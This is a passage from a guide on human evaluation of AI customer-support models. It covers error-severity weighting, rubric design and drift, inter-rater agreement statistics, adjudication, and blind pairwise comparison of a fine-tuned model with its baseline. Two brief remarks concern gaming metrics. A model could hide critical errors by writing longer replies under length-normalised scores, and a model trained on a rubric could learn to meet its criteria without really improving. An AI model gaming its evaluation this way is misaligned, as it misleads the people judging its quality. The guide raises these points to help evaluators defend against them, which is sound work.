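The method separates Reply B from the other two far more clearly than the unweighted average did. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports a similar result in translation, where marking errors distinguished systems that overall ratings had not. Marking also shows which words are at fault, so a second reviewer can check the verdict more easily.

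Reviewers should mark each mistake once. Reply A gives the wrong return window and therefore the wrong decision, which counts as one mistake. If reviewers counted it twice, the penalty would depend on how finely each reviewer divided the sentence.

The result depends heavily on where reviewers draw the line between major and critical errors. If a reviewer marked the false promise in Reply C as major, the reply's penalty would fall from 26 to 6, much closer to Reply B's than to Reply A's. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level from their translation study because its definition often depends on context, and they expected raters to apply it subjectively. A company knows its own context, so it can list its critical errors in advance and include "promises a refund in less than 10 working days", so that reviewers don't have to decide each time.

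The choice of weights can also change which model scores better. Suppose that in 100 replies, one model makes four critical errors and no others, while another makes one minor error in every reply. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, each model has 100 penalty points. *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, uses weights of 50, 150 and 1,500. A critical error then counts as much as 30 minor ones instead of 25, and the first model has the worse score, with 6,000 penalty points to the second's 5,000. A shop should report the number of critical errors separately rather than rely on the weights, so that managers can judge for themselves how much it matters that four in every hundred customers were wrongly treated.

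Adjusting the score for length makes matters worse for support replies. *LQM* (2026), another translation method, subtracts the penalty per word from a perfect score:

score = 100 × (1 − P/L), but never less than 0,

where P is the total penalty and L is the number of words. This makes sense for translations, since longer texts offer more opportunities for error. But a wrongful refusal in a reply of 250 words would score 90, almost as much as Reply B, whose one minor error in 12 words gives it 92. A model could hide its worst mistakes by writing more.

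*MQM-APE* (2024) caps the total penalty at 25, so a single critical error gives a text the worst possible score. This resembles the critical-error rule, except that five major errors have the same effect.

### General criteria or criteria for each case

The questions in the invented rubric would suit any return. A company can also write criteria for one case only, such as "says that the member can still return the headphones on day 34". The reviewer then doesn't have to work out the right decision, but somebody who knows the policy has to write criteria for every case.

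HealthBench, an OpenAI test of medical conversations, does this on a large scale. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) compares general and specific criteria for a health question. A general criterion might require "all relevant clinical facts", while a specific one would require guidance on the dose of a painkiller for a user who weighs 50 kg. A grader needs much less medical knowledge to apply the specific criterion.

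Each HealthBench criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, as *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) explains. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, describe the calculation. A grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion, adds up the points for those it meets and divides by the total of all positive points. Suppose the invented shop wrote three criteria in this style:

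- Allows the return: +10
- Gives the last date for the return: +4
- Promises the money in less than 10 working days: −10

Reply B scores 10/14, or 0.71. Reply A scores 0. Reply C also scores 0 because its false promise cancels the points for allowing the return. With a penalty of −5, Reply C would score 0.36 but still be unfit to send. Negative points can therefore replace the critical-error rule only if they are large enough to cancel all the other points.

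*ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical test with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of them. This prevents a model from accumulating points through many weak replies. But the threshold is only a number of criteria, so a reply can reach it without meeting the most important one.

#### Can a language model write the criteria?

Writing criteria for every case takes a lot of work, so companies have good reason to try using language models for it. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Models were told to reflect expert standards and wrote 8 to 16 criteria for a case, based on the service policy and several sample replies. The criteria had weights from 1 to 5 for merits and −1 or −2 for faults.

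Gao and colleagues used these criteria to train a support model. For their benchmark, they scored dialogue quality, policy compliance and tool use from 1 to 5, and checked separately for serious risks such as overpromising. Under the instructions, a reply with a serious safety violation gets the lowest policy score, however good the rest of it is.

One example from Gao and colleagues shows how difficult it is to choose criteria and weights. A customer asks how many accounts she can verify with one identity card. A correct answer has a weight of 5, the same as a friendly tone (3) and a suitable form of address (2) combined. Two other criteria, weighted 3 each, both require the reply to leave out things the customer didn't ask about, so one irrelevant sentence counts against it twice. With the weights added up, a reply that failed only on accuracy would still get 19 of 24 points. The researchers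 avoided this by showing a judge model the weights and having it give an overall score from 1 to 5.

The wording of criteria with negative weights can also mislead. One of them, with a weight of −2, is written as an instruction not to make guarantees. A reviewer could answer "yes" to mean that the reply made no guarantees, and the reply would lose points. A criterion with a negative weight should describe the fault itself, as in "guarantees an outcome".

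These criteria still helped in training. When Gao and colleagues left them out, the model's overall benchmark score fell from 83.6 to 81.9 out of 100, and its tool-use score fell from 4.11 to 3.90 out of 5. The effect is modest, and models did the scoring.

RubricBench tests more directly whether people can rely on such criteria. Zhang and colleagues asked two human raters to use a rubric to choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs. The raters chose the answer that the original data marked as better in 92% of cases with rubrics written by human experts, but in only 61% with rubrics written by Google's Gemini, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

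The study was small, and many of the pairs were deliberately hard, with a worse answer that was longer, better formatted or more confident. The raters always had a rubric, so the experiment can't show whether the model's rubrics were worse than none. LLM judges did slightly or considerably better with model-written rubrics than without any. Despite these limits, the 31-point gap is strong evidence that a poor rubric can mislead a capable reviewer, because the raters, the task and the answers were the same in both conditions.

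The model-written rubrics went wrong mostly in what they checked. In one case, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate, while the model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that invents a rate of 3% scores higher under the model's rubric. Similarly, when a customer asks about a return without saying when she bought the product, a support model can either ask for the date or assume one.

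Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models reproduced between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and more than half of the criteria they wrote matched none of the experts'. Longer lists were not reliably better. One method averaged 13 criteria and still missed about 60% of what the experts required.

A compromise is to let a model draft the criteria and have experts correct them. In *MedDialogRubrics*, Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026) used medical guidelines and language models to produce candidate criteria for 5,200 invented patients, and clinicians then reviewed and filtered the criteria. This saves time, but experts will probably find it easier to delete a bad criterion than to notice a missing one. It would be safer for them to write down the two or three essential points before seeing the draft.

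For most support reviews, a general rubric with a short answer key for each case should be enough. In the invented case, the key would read: "Allow the return; last day is day 45; refund takes 5 to 10 working days." A policy expert can write this in a minute or two, and the company can reuse it for every new version of the model until the policy changes.

### Criteria drift

Reviewers often want to change a rubric once they start using it, even if the team prepared it carefully. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. In their study, nine practitioners evaluated a model that extracted names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria.

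Two participants began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most entities were proper nouns. Another realised that the original instructions left out some rules that mattered. A participant who had chosen criteria before looking at any outputs said the software should make everyone read at least 20 outputs first.

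People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would solve this circular problem, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they happened to see, and a new model would produce different outputs. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they find out which mistakes students make.

Later studies offer some support. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), one participant scoring medical cases had a criterion for blood loss and added one for age after noticing that the same loss is more serious in a child. Participants in *iRULER* (2026) found logical flaws in their rubrics when they applied them to real writing.

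But the amount of drift may depend on how much people know beforehand. The participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues had only one session, with a prepared task from outside their own work. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), education experts helped write criteria for a chatbot and then tried it. They found some usability problems, but the team made no major changes to the structure of the criteria. Support reviewers also start with a written policy, so their criteria for decisions should change less than those for tone or completeness.

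Changes to a rubric can improve it or lower the standard. If a reviewer at the invented shop notices that replies never mention the cost of postage, adding a criterion for it improves the rubric. If she stops objecting to a missing return date after reading 100 replies without one, the model's output has in effect changed the standard she judges it by. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows* raises the same doubt about whether participants discover what they really want or merely react to the outputs they see.

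Zhang and colleagues had experts write their rubrics without seeing any answers, so the answers could not influence the rubrics. A company can write its first draft the same way, revise it during the pilot, and then keep it unchanged for the main review. Reviewers who find a new problem after that should record it in a free-text field rather than change the rubric on their own.

If the problem is serious enough to justify a new criterion, the team has to apply it to the replies it has already scored. Otherwise, reviewers will judge later replies more strictly. This matters most when a company compares two models, because a change of criteria halfway through can look like a difference in quality. The team can also mix a few old replies with settled scores into each new batch. If reviewers start to pass a reply that failed a month earlier, and nobody has changed the rubric or the policy, they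 have probably become more lenient.

### Do rubrics reward box-ticking?

A reply can meet every criterion and still be poor. Suppose the member in the invented case writes that she has asked about the headphones three times and nobody has answered. The model replies: "Yes, you can return them. Please post them by 14 May. You will have your money within 10 working days." The reply gets a "yes" on all six criteria, but an experienced agent would at least have apologised for not replying sooner.

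The danger grows when a company trains its model on the same criteria. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* describes a similar test on HealthBench. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, wrote criteria that overlapped moderately with the physicians', and the scores from the two sets correlated. But when the researchers altered replies to pass the model's criteria, the replies' scores on the physicians' criteria did not improve. A rubric can therefore seem sound when it is used to score existing replies but fail as a target for improving them.

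Expert-written criteria should be a better target, but they don't remove the problem. Flathers and colleagues warn that HealthBench scores measure how well replies follow a rubric in fixed conversations and are not evidence that a model is safe or effective for mental-health support.

The usual remedy is to add an overall question, such as "Would you send this reply unchanged?", and ask for a reason. It works best if reviewers answer it before they see the criteria, because afterwards they may just count how many the reply meets. Zhang and colleagues observed this in an LLM judge, which wrote that both answers failed an essential requirement, then chose one because it met four of the five criteria. Answering the overall question first may let a general impression influence reviewers' answers on the individual criteria, so they should be able to revise their overall verdict at the end, and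 the company should keep both the original and revised verdicts.

The overall verdict should be able to fail a reply but not to pass one with a critical error. Reply C fails because of its false promise, even if a reviewer would send it. If a reviewer rejects the reply to the customer who had asked three times, it fails even though it passed every criterion, and the team can see from the reviewer's reason ("ignores that she has been waiting") what the rubric lacks. If reviewers often mark "no" for the next step but would send the reply anyway, that criterion may not matter much.

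Overall verdicts bring back some of the personal taste that the rubric was meant to limit. Requiring reviewers to give a reason helps, because a second reviewer can check "ignores her earlier messages" against the conversation but can do little with "doesn't feel right". A company that also trains on its rubric should keep some criteria out of the training and use them only for review. If replies improve only on the criteria used in training, the model has learned to meet those criteria rather than to handle support better in general.

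## Agreement between reviewers

Two qualified reviewers with the same records and the same rubric will still sometimes give a reply different verdicts. A company needs to know how often this happens, because otherwise it can't tell how far a model's pass rate depends on who read its replies. To find out, it has at least two people judge some of the same replies without seeing each other's answers. Inter-rater agreement is how far their verdicts match. (Airbnb's "agreement" scores, by contrast, compared agents' annotations with what the same agents then did.)

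### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of replies on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can be high even if neither reads the replies. If each reviewer passes 94% of replies at random, both pass the same reply 88.36% of the time (0.94 × 0.94) and both fail it 0.36% of the time (0.06 × 0.06), so they agree on 88.72% of replies by chance.

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

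kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the reviewers would agree if each kept the same pass rate but their verdicts were unrelated. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

### How the pass rate changes kappa

The table shows two invented batches of 200 replies, each judged by two reviewers. The shop drew the ordinary batch at random and filled the difficult batch with cases that its model often gets wrong.

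| Invented example | Ordinary batch | Difficult batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers pass the reply | 180 | 92 |
| Both fail it | 4 | 92 |
| Only reviewer 1 passes it | 8 | 8 |
| Only reviewer 2 passes it | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 (explained below) | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The reviewers disagree on 16 replies in each batch, but kappa is 0.29 in the ordinary batch and 0.84 in the other. In the ordinary batch, each reviewer passes 188 replies, or 94%, so they would agree on 88.7% of replies by chance, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887). Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

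The low kappa is still informative, because the two reviewers mostly failed different replies in the ordinary batch. When one reviewer failed a reply in that batch, the other also failed it only a third of the time (4 of 12), compared with 92% in the difficult batch. This matters because the shop runs the review to find faulty replies. The ordinary batch's failure rate is 2% if the shop counts only replies that both reviewers failed, and 10% if it counts every reply that either failed.

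However, a low kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers are worse at their job. Suppose each reviewer independently gives the wrong verdict on about 4% of replies, whether good or faulty, and that 2% of the ordinary batch and half of the difficult batch are faulty. The same two people would then produce both sets of results. About two thirds of each reviewer's rejections in the ordinary batch would be mistakes, because nearly all the replies in that batch are good.

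The ordinary batch also fits the opposite explanation, that all 20 replies failed by either reviewer are faulty and each reviewer missed eight of them. No statistic can show which explanation is right, so somebody has to read the 16 disputed replies.

Kappa is also imprecise when failures are rare. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.54 in the ordinary batch, compared with 0.76 to 0.92 in the difficult one.

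### Does Gwet's AC1 solve the problem?

Some researchers replace kappa with a statistic called AC1, proposed by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa, but a different quantity takes the place of chance agreement:

AC1 = (observed agreement − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average of the two pass rates. In the ordinary batch, γ is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.113, and AC1 is 0.91. Gwet assumes that reviewers guess on only some replies, and that when they guess they are equally likely to pass or fail the reply. A very high pass rate therefore suggests that they seldom guessed, so AC1 makes a smaller correction.

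*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a statistic such as AC1 whenever one answer makes up more than about 60% of the total, which would include almost any review of a support model good enough to consider using. But Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, point out that γ, AC1's term for chance agreement, is the rate at which two reviewers judging independently with the same pass rate would disagree. AC1 can therefore be high even when the verdicts are unrelated. In one of their examples, two raters each give a positive rating 90% of the time and agree as rarely as those rates allow, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

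The objection is serious for support reviews. Two people who each failed 6% of the invented shop's replies at random would have an AC1 of about 0.87. If one person passed every reply unread and a careful colleague failed 6%, they would have 94% raw agreement and an AC1 of 0.94, both higher than the real reviewers achieved in the ordinary batch. Their kappa, however, would be 0. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports kappas of 0 for this reason, in samples where one annotator chose the same label throughout.

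*BanTMedQA* (2026), a collection of medical questions and answers in Bangla, shows how far agreement statistics can diverge on real data. Two raters each approved 95% of the pairs they checked. Their raw agreement was 90.4% and their AC1 was 0.89, but their kappa was −0.01. These figures imply that the raters almost never rejected the same pair. The paper sensibly does not claim high agreement beyond chance, and it prints the full table of counts.

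A company should print that table too. Anyone who has the four counts can calculate all these statistics and see how many failures both reviewers marked. *RupeeBias* (2026) replaces kappa with a prevalence-adjusted version (PABAK) that depends only on raw agreement and the number of possible answers. With two answers, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1. It would be 0.84 for both of the invented batches, so it adds no information beyond raw agreement.

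### More reviewers and more levels

Cohen's kappa is designed for two reviewers and answers in no particular order. Other cases need a related statistic:

| Statistic | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | Two reviewers choose between ordered levels, such as three levels of courtesy. |
| Fleiss's kappa | Every reply has the same number of reviewers, often three or more, but not always the same people. |
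| Krippendorff's alpha | The number of reviewers varies or some verdicts are missing. It also works for ordered levels and numerical scores. |

Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. With the commonly used quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between ratings, so on a three-level scale a one-level difference counts a quarter as much as a two-level difference. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters often disagreed about how easy a model was to obtain and run, but always by a single level. Their weighted kappa was 0.91, and their unweighted kappa was lower.

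Treating a one-level difference between reviewers as minor is appropriate for a courtesy scale, where the middle and top levels are both acceptable. It would be misleading if one of the boundaries separated replies that are fit to send from replies that are not, because a one-level difference across that boundary would change the decision.

None of these statistics removes the effect of a lopsided pass rate. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* notes that the paradox affects all measures built like kappa.

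### What reviewers achieve in practice

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues asked 16 experts to compare AI-written research reports. Three experts independently chose the better report in each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.43. Chance agreement is about 50% with two possible answers in random order, so (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 gives the same figure.

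Agreement varied with the subject. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. The team also deliberately made the task hard by keeping only the two best reports for each question. Experts comparing a good report with an obviously bad one would have agreed more often.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ComboShoppingBench*, tested AI shopping assistants at the Chinese retailer JD.com. Two annotators judged 30 of one assistant's responses against a detailed rubric, which required 700 pass-or-fail decisions from each of them:

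| What they judged | Decisions | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the products met the request | 436 | 97.5% | 0.34 |
| Quality of the written response | 150 | 96.0% | 0.23 |
| Accuracy of the prices and totals | 114 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Overall | 700 | 97.6% | 0.53 |

Li and colleagues explain that kappa is low for the first two criteria because most labels were passes. The overall kappa of 0.53 is higher than the kappas for the two criteria that account for five sixths of the decisions. A company that reported only an overall kappa could likewise hide its least reliable criteria. Artstein warns that a single coefficient can hide differences between items and between annotators, and recommends using agreement studies to explore those differences, not just to accept or reject a set of labels.

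Kappas from different tasks are hard to compare. The shopping annotators disagreed on only 4% of their verdicts and the research experts on 29%, yet the kappa for the quality of shopping responses was lower (0.23, against 0.43 for the experts).

### Where the customary thresholds come from

Many papers describe a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect". Landis and Koch introduced these labels in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and used them to discuss one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis from patients' records.

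A stricter convention, from Klaus Krippendorff's work on content analysis (the systematic coding of texts), treats 0.8 as good and values from about 0.67 to 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Jean Carletta brought it into language research with *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*. The paper also included Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on what the coding is for, but other researchers often repeated the numbers without it.

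Carletta later challenged the convention herself. *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, which she wrote with Reidsma, shows that machine learning can tolerate labels with low reliability if the disagreements look like random noise. If the disagreements follow a pattern, a model can learn it, and its test results then look better than they should. The same distinction matters in a support review, though kappa could be the same in both cases. A reviewer who makes occasional random mistakes affects all models about equally, but one who fails every reply without an apology will penalise whichever model apologises less.

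The thresholds therefore don't deserve much authority, and they make it easy to mislabel results. The ordinary batch would count as "fair" by its kappa but "almost perfect" by its AC1. Vach and Gerke argue against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, because it tends to be much higher than kappa. *RupeeBias* applies the labels to its prevalence-adjusted figure, which raises a similar problem.

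A more useful test is whether the disagreement could change the decision. If the invented shop requires a failure rate below 5%, the ordinary batch does not show whether the model meets that limit, because the rate is 2% by one count and 10% by the other. If the limit is 15%, the model meets it by both counts. Within one project, a fixed threshold can still help identify batches that need another look. Lv and colleagues, for example, re-examined every batch whose kappa was below 0.4.

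### Why reviewers disagree

An agreement statistic doesn't explain why the verdicts differ, and the remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | Invented example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | A reviewer reads "day 34" as "day 54" and fails a correct reply. | Correct the verdict. |
| An unclear rubric | The reply says "within 45 days", and reviewers disagree on whether this counts as a date. | Discuss it in a calibration session and clarify the rubric. |
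| Missing context | Only one reviewer opened the membership record. | Show both reviewers the record and have them judge the reply again. |
| An unclear policy | The customer became a member after buying the headphones, and the policy doesn't cover this. | Ask whoever owns the policy for a ruling. |
| A difference of values | A customer misses the deadline because she was in hospital. The reply politely refuses the return, and one reviewer thinks it should have offered to ask for an exception. | Keep both verdicts and let a manager decide what the shop wants. |

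Reviewers' written reasons often reveal why they disagree. Giving them some replies a second time, as in the qualification test, also helps. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes comparing agreement between annotators with each annotator's own consistency over time. If reviewers disagree with each other but each gives the same verdict both times, they probably have different standards or values. If they also contradict themselves, the case may be ambiguous or difficult, or the reviewing may be careless.

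#### Calibration sessions

In a calibration session, reviewers score and discuss the same replies, as in the rubric's pilot, until they apply the rubric in the same way. Lv and colleagues required expert candidates to match the agreed answers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs and then discuss the results with the lead annotator. During the main work, 5% of the pairs in each batch had known answers, and anyone whose accuracy fell below 80% over 50 such pairs had to stop and retrain.

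Twenty practice items are enough for a discussion but too few for a strong test. A reviewer who matches the agreed answers 70% of the time in the long run has a 24% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on securing AI systems that retrieve documents, used a test of 100 items with a pass mark of 95%, and all 32 annotators passed.

Discussion can also produce agreement for the wrong reason. If the most senior person believes members have 30 days, the others may defer. The session leader should therefore have the policy open and ask reviewers to cite the rule that supports their verdict.

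The company should then measure agreement between verdicts reviewers gave independently on new replies nobody has discussed. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports a kappa of 1.00 for 15 free-text fields but explains that annotators had entered this text by consensus, so the figure is not evidence of reliability.

#### Adjudication

Reviewers will still disagree on some replies after calibration, but the company needs one verdict on each reply to calculate a pass rate. In adjudication, a third person reviews the disputed reply and decides. *Protection Is Not One Event* required this person to come from outside the original pair, a sensible precaution because most people are reluctant to overrule themselves. Adjudicators should see both reviewers' reasons but not their names, so they don't just side with the more experienced colleague.

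Leaving out the disputed replies would take less work but distort the result. Without its 16 disputed replies, the ordinary batch would have four failures in 184, or 2.2%, even if most of the disputed replies were faulty. Lv and colleagues discarded pairs on which the experts could not reach a majority, and Airbnb also filtered its examples, but both were mainly collecting training data.

#### Keeping the disagreement

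Adjudication is the wrong way to settle disagreements that come from reviewers' different values. In the hospital case, both reviewers know the policy and have read the whole conversation. A third opinion would create a majority but would not make the outvoted reviewer wrong. The company learns more from seeing that experienced agents disagree about strictly refusing customers in hardship, because the disagreement may be a reason to change the policy or to have the model pass such cases to a person.

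The review report can then state how often reviewers disagreed alongside the pass rate, for example "reviewers disagreed on 9 of 14 hardship cases". Labels such as "disputed on courtesy" are better kept separate from critical errors. Whether a member has 30 days or 45 is a question of fact, and a company that records a factual mistake as a difference of opinion is unlikely to correct it.

### Using several reviewers for each reply

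A company can also reduce the effect of individual mistakes by averaging several reviewers' scores. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, point out that researchers often average their ratings but report only the reliability of a single rater, which understates how dependable the average is. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

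Here r is the reliability of one reviewer's scores and k is the number of reviewers. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies rather than differences between reviewers. If r is 0.5, the combined scores of three reviewers have a reliability of 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. Five reviewers raise it to 0.83, and it takes nine to reach 0.9.

Wong and Paritosh tested the idea on 353 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity of meaning. In the original data, reliability was 0.59 for a single rating and 0.95 for the average of 13 ratings. They also collected two new sets of ratings, each with 13 ratings per pair. Agreement between the two sets was 0.57 for single ratings and 0.94 for the averages.

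The formula applies to averages of numerical scores. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes on yes-or-no questions, but a simple calculation shows that voting can help too. Suppose each of Lv's experts independently had an 83% chance of choosing the better report. Two experts would agree about 71% of the time, as they did in the study, but the majority of three would be right 92% of the time. Lv and colleagues call the 71.4% agreement rate a practical upper bound for a model trained on these labels. However, they test their models against the majority's choice, which is probably more accurate than one expert's, so the 71.4% is a poor guide to the best possible result.

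Three reviewers cost three times as much as one, and a low r may be a sign of a poor rubric, which would be cheaper to fix than adding reviewers. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the reliability of both a single rating and the average, because the first describes the labelling process and the second describes the scores that people use. A company may be able to have two people judge each reply and call in a third only when they disagree.

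### When reviewers agree and are wrong

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Agreement statistics measure only reliability. In the invented shop, suppose three reviewers all learned last year's rule, which gave members 30 days. They judge 40 replies to members who are between day 31 and day 45. Half of the replies correctly allow the return, half wrongly refuse it, and none has any other fault. All three reviewers fail the 20 correct replies and pass the 20 wrong ones. Raw agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, but every verdict is wrong.

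Adding reviewers who learned the same rule would not help. The calculation for the majority of three applies only when the experts make their mistakes independently, and here they all make the same one. Improving the review would lower agreement at first. If one of the three reads the new policy, she will disagree with her colleagues on all 40 replies, and a manager who looks only at kappa may conclude that she needs retraining.

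Something similar may have happened in the shopping study. An expert reviewed 65 of the decisions, including all those on which the two annotators disagreed, and could overrule them. The annotators failed the same response on the same quality criterion only once and disagreed six times, according to a calculation from the published figures. The final labels contain 19 failures for response quality, so the expert must have failed at least 12 decisions that both annotators had passed, despite their raw agreement of 96%. Li and colleagues do not discuss this. The expert may have applied a stricter standard, or the annotators may have overlooked the same faults.

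An adjudicator who reads only the disputed replies can't discover mistakes that both reviewers made. In the ordinary batch, she would read 16 replies and none of the 180 that both reviewers passed. The shop should also give her a random sample of those 180, mixed in with the others so that she doesn't know which are disputed. If she checks 60 of the agreed passes against the policy and the customers' records and finds nothing wrong, the shop can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the agreed passes are faulty, provided her knowledge of the policy is up to date.

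## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its baseline

A company that has fine-tuned a model must decide whether the new model should replace the baseline, which is usually the model or system already in use. The most direct test is a pairwise comparison, in which both models answer the same customer messages and a reviewer decides which reply is better. The reviewer's strictness and the difficulty of each message then affect both models. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that people can agree more often when they compare two texts than when they rate each one separately.

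### Setting up the comparison

Suppose the invented shop draws 300 recent messages at random. For each one, both models receive the same conversation, customer record, policy and tools. The shop keeps the first reply each model writes, because a customer would get that reply, not the best of several. The reviewer sees the case context and the two unlabelled replies, picks the better one or declares a tie, and gives a reason.

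The baseline needs carefully written instructions, or fine-tuning may get credit for a gain that a better prompt would also have achieved. In tests on GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate against professionals by 5 percentage points with a prompt that mostly told the model to check its formatting.

The order of the two replies should be random, because reviewers may favour one position. Experts in Wu and Aji's study tended to prefer the second answer, which would give the tuned model an unfair advantage if its reply always came second. In a small review, it is safer to put each model first in exactly half of the pairs than to toss a coin for each pair.

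Reviewers also need the option of a tie. If they have to pick a winner between two equally good replies, they will choose more or less at random, and the shop won't find out how often the models were equally good. Separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad" are better still, because they distinguish a tie between two correct replies from a tie between two wrongful refusals.

### Hiding which model wrote the reply

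Reviewers with a stake in the result may favour one of the models, and hiding the models' names may not prevent this. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the filenames but left the replies unedited, and they acknowledge that graders may still have recognised the models from the text. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

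The problem is worse for a fine-tuned support model because it has learned to write like the company's own agents. A reviewer who has often typed "Thanks for getting in touch, happy to help!" will recognise the greeting at once, while the baseline's greeting sounds like any other chatbot's.

The shop can make the two models harder to tell apart. It can give the baseline a style guide and a few sample replies, which also makes the comparison fairer. It can cut standard greetings and signatures from both replies. It can also add some pairs in which a human agent wrote one of the replies, so that the house style no longer identifies the tuned model. Having another language model rewrite both replies in a neutral style would hide more of the stylistic differences, but it might also correct or introduce errors.

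The shop can test the disguise by asking people to guess which reply came from the tuned model. About 50% correct would mean they can't tell. The guessers should not be the reviewers, who might assume that the better reply came from the new model. If the guessers are usually right, the reviewers' preferences deserve less trust. Their verdicts on facts are less affected, because a reviewer who recognises the tuned model can still check whether members have 45 days.

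### What a preference leaves out

As the choice between Replies A and C showed, the winning reply may still be unfit to send. The losing reply may also be usable.

Patwardhan and colleagues measured the second problem by asking other experts to re-rate the tasks GPT-5 had lost to a professional. The experts judged the model's work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of the new ratings, including roughly 3% where they judged it catastrophic. In another 23%, they thought the model had done better than the professional. In the remaining ratings, nearly half the total, they found the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. A loss could therefore mean anything from a missing detail to dangerous advice.

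For this reason, reviewers should also use the company's rubric to judge whether each reply is fit to send. The table shows invented results for the shop's 300 pairs.

| Invented example | Baseline's reply is fit to send | Baseline's reply is not |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's reply is fit to send | 255 | 10 |
| Tuned model's reply is not | 26 | 9 |

The tuned model failed 35 times (11.7%) and the baseline 19 times (6.3%). Reviewers could still prefer the tuned model in 60% of the pairs, for example if it sounded warmer in most of the 255 pairs where both replies were acceptable.

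In 264 pairs, both replies passed or both failed, so only the other 36 help show which model fails more often. The tuned model's reply was the one that failed in 26 of those 36. By McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time if the models were equally likely to be the one that failed. On these figures, the shop should keep the baseline for now, even though its reviewers preferred the tuned model's replies.

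### How length and style sway the choice

Reviewers tend to prefer longer replies even when both are correct. In Wu and Aji's experiment, long correct answers had an expected score of 67% against short correct ones, based on crowd workers' ratings, and 68% based on experts' ratings. This preference may be partly justified, since a longer answer can contain more useful detail. But the experts also rated long answers with grammatical mistakes above short answers without any, giving the long ones an expected score of 61%.

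Presentation matters in professional work too. On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was particularly strong on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that little is known about what keeps the experts from judging on superficial characteristics. In another test they examined, evaluators were told to take the view of a reasonable client. A support company could similarly ask "Which reply would you send to this customer?" instead of "Which reply is better?"

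Wu and Aji also asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This made GPT-4 a better judge, especially of accuracy. It did not significantly improve the crowd workers' judgments, so separate questions are of little use to reviewers who can't check the answers.

Fine-tuning often changes the length of replies, so the company should report the average length for both models. It can also look separately at pairs where the replies are about equally long. If reviewers prefer the invented shop's tuned model in 60% of all decided pairs but in only 51% of those with replies of similar length, length may explain much of its lead. The shop should then check what the extra words add. Adding a return date that Reply B should have included is a real improvement, but adding a second apology probably isn't.

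### Airbnb's comparison

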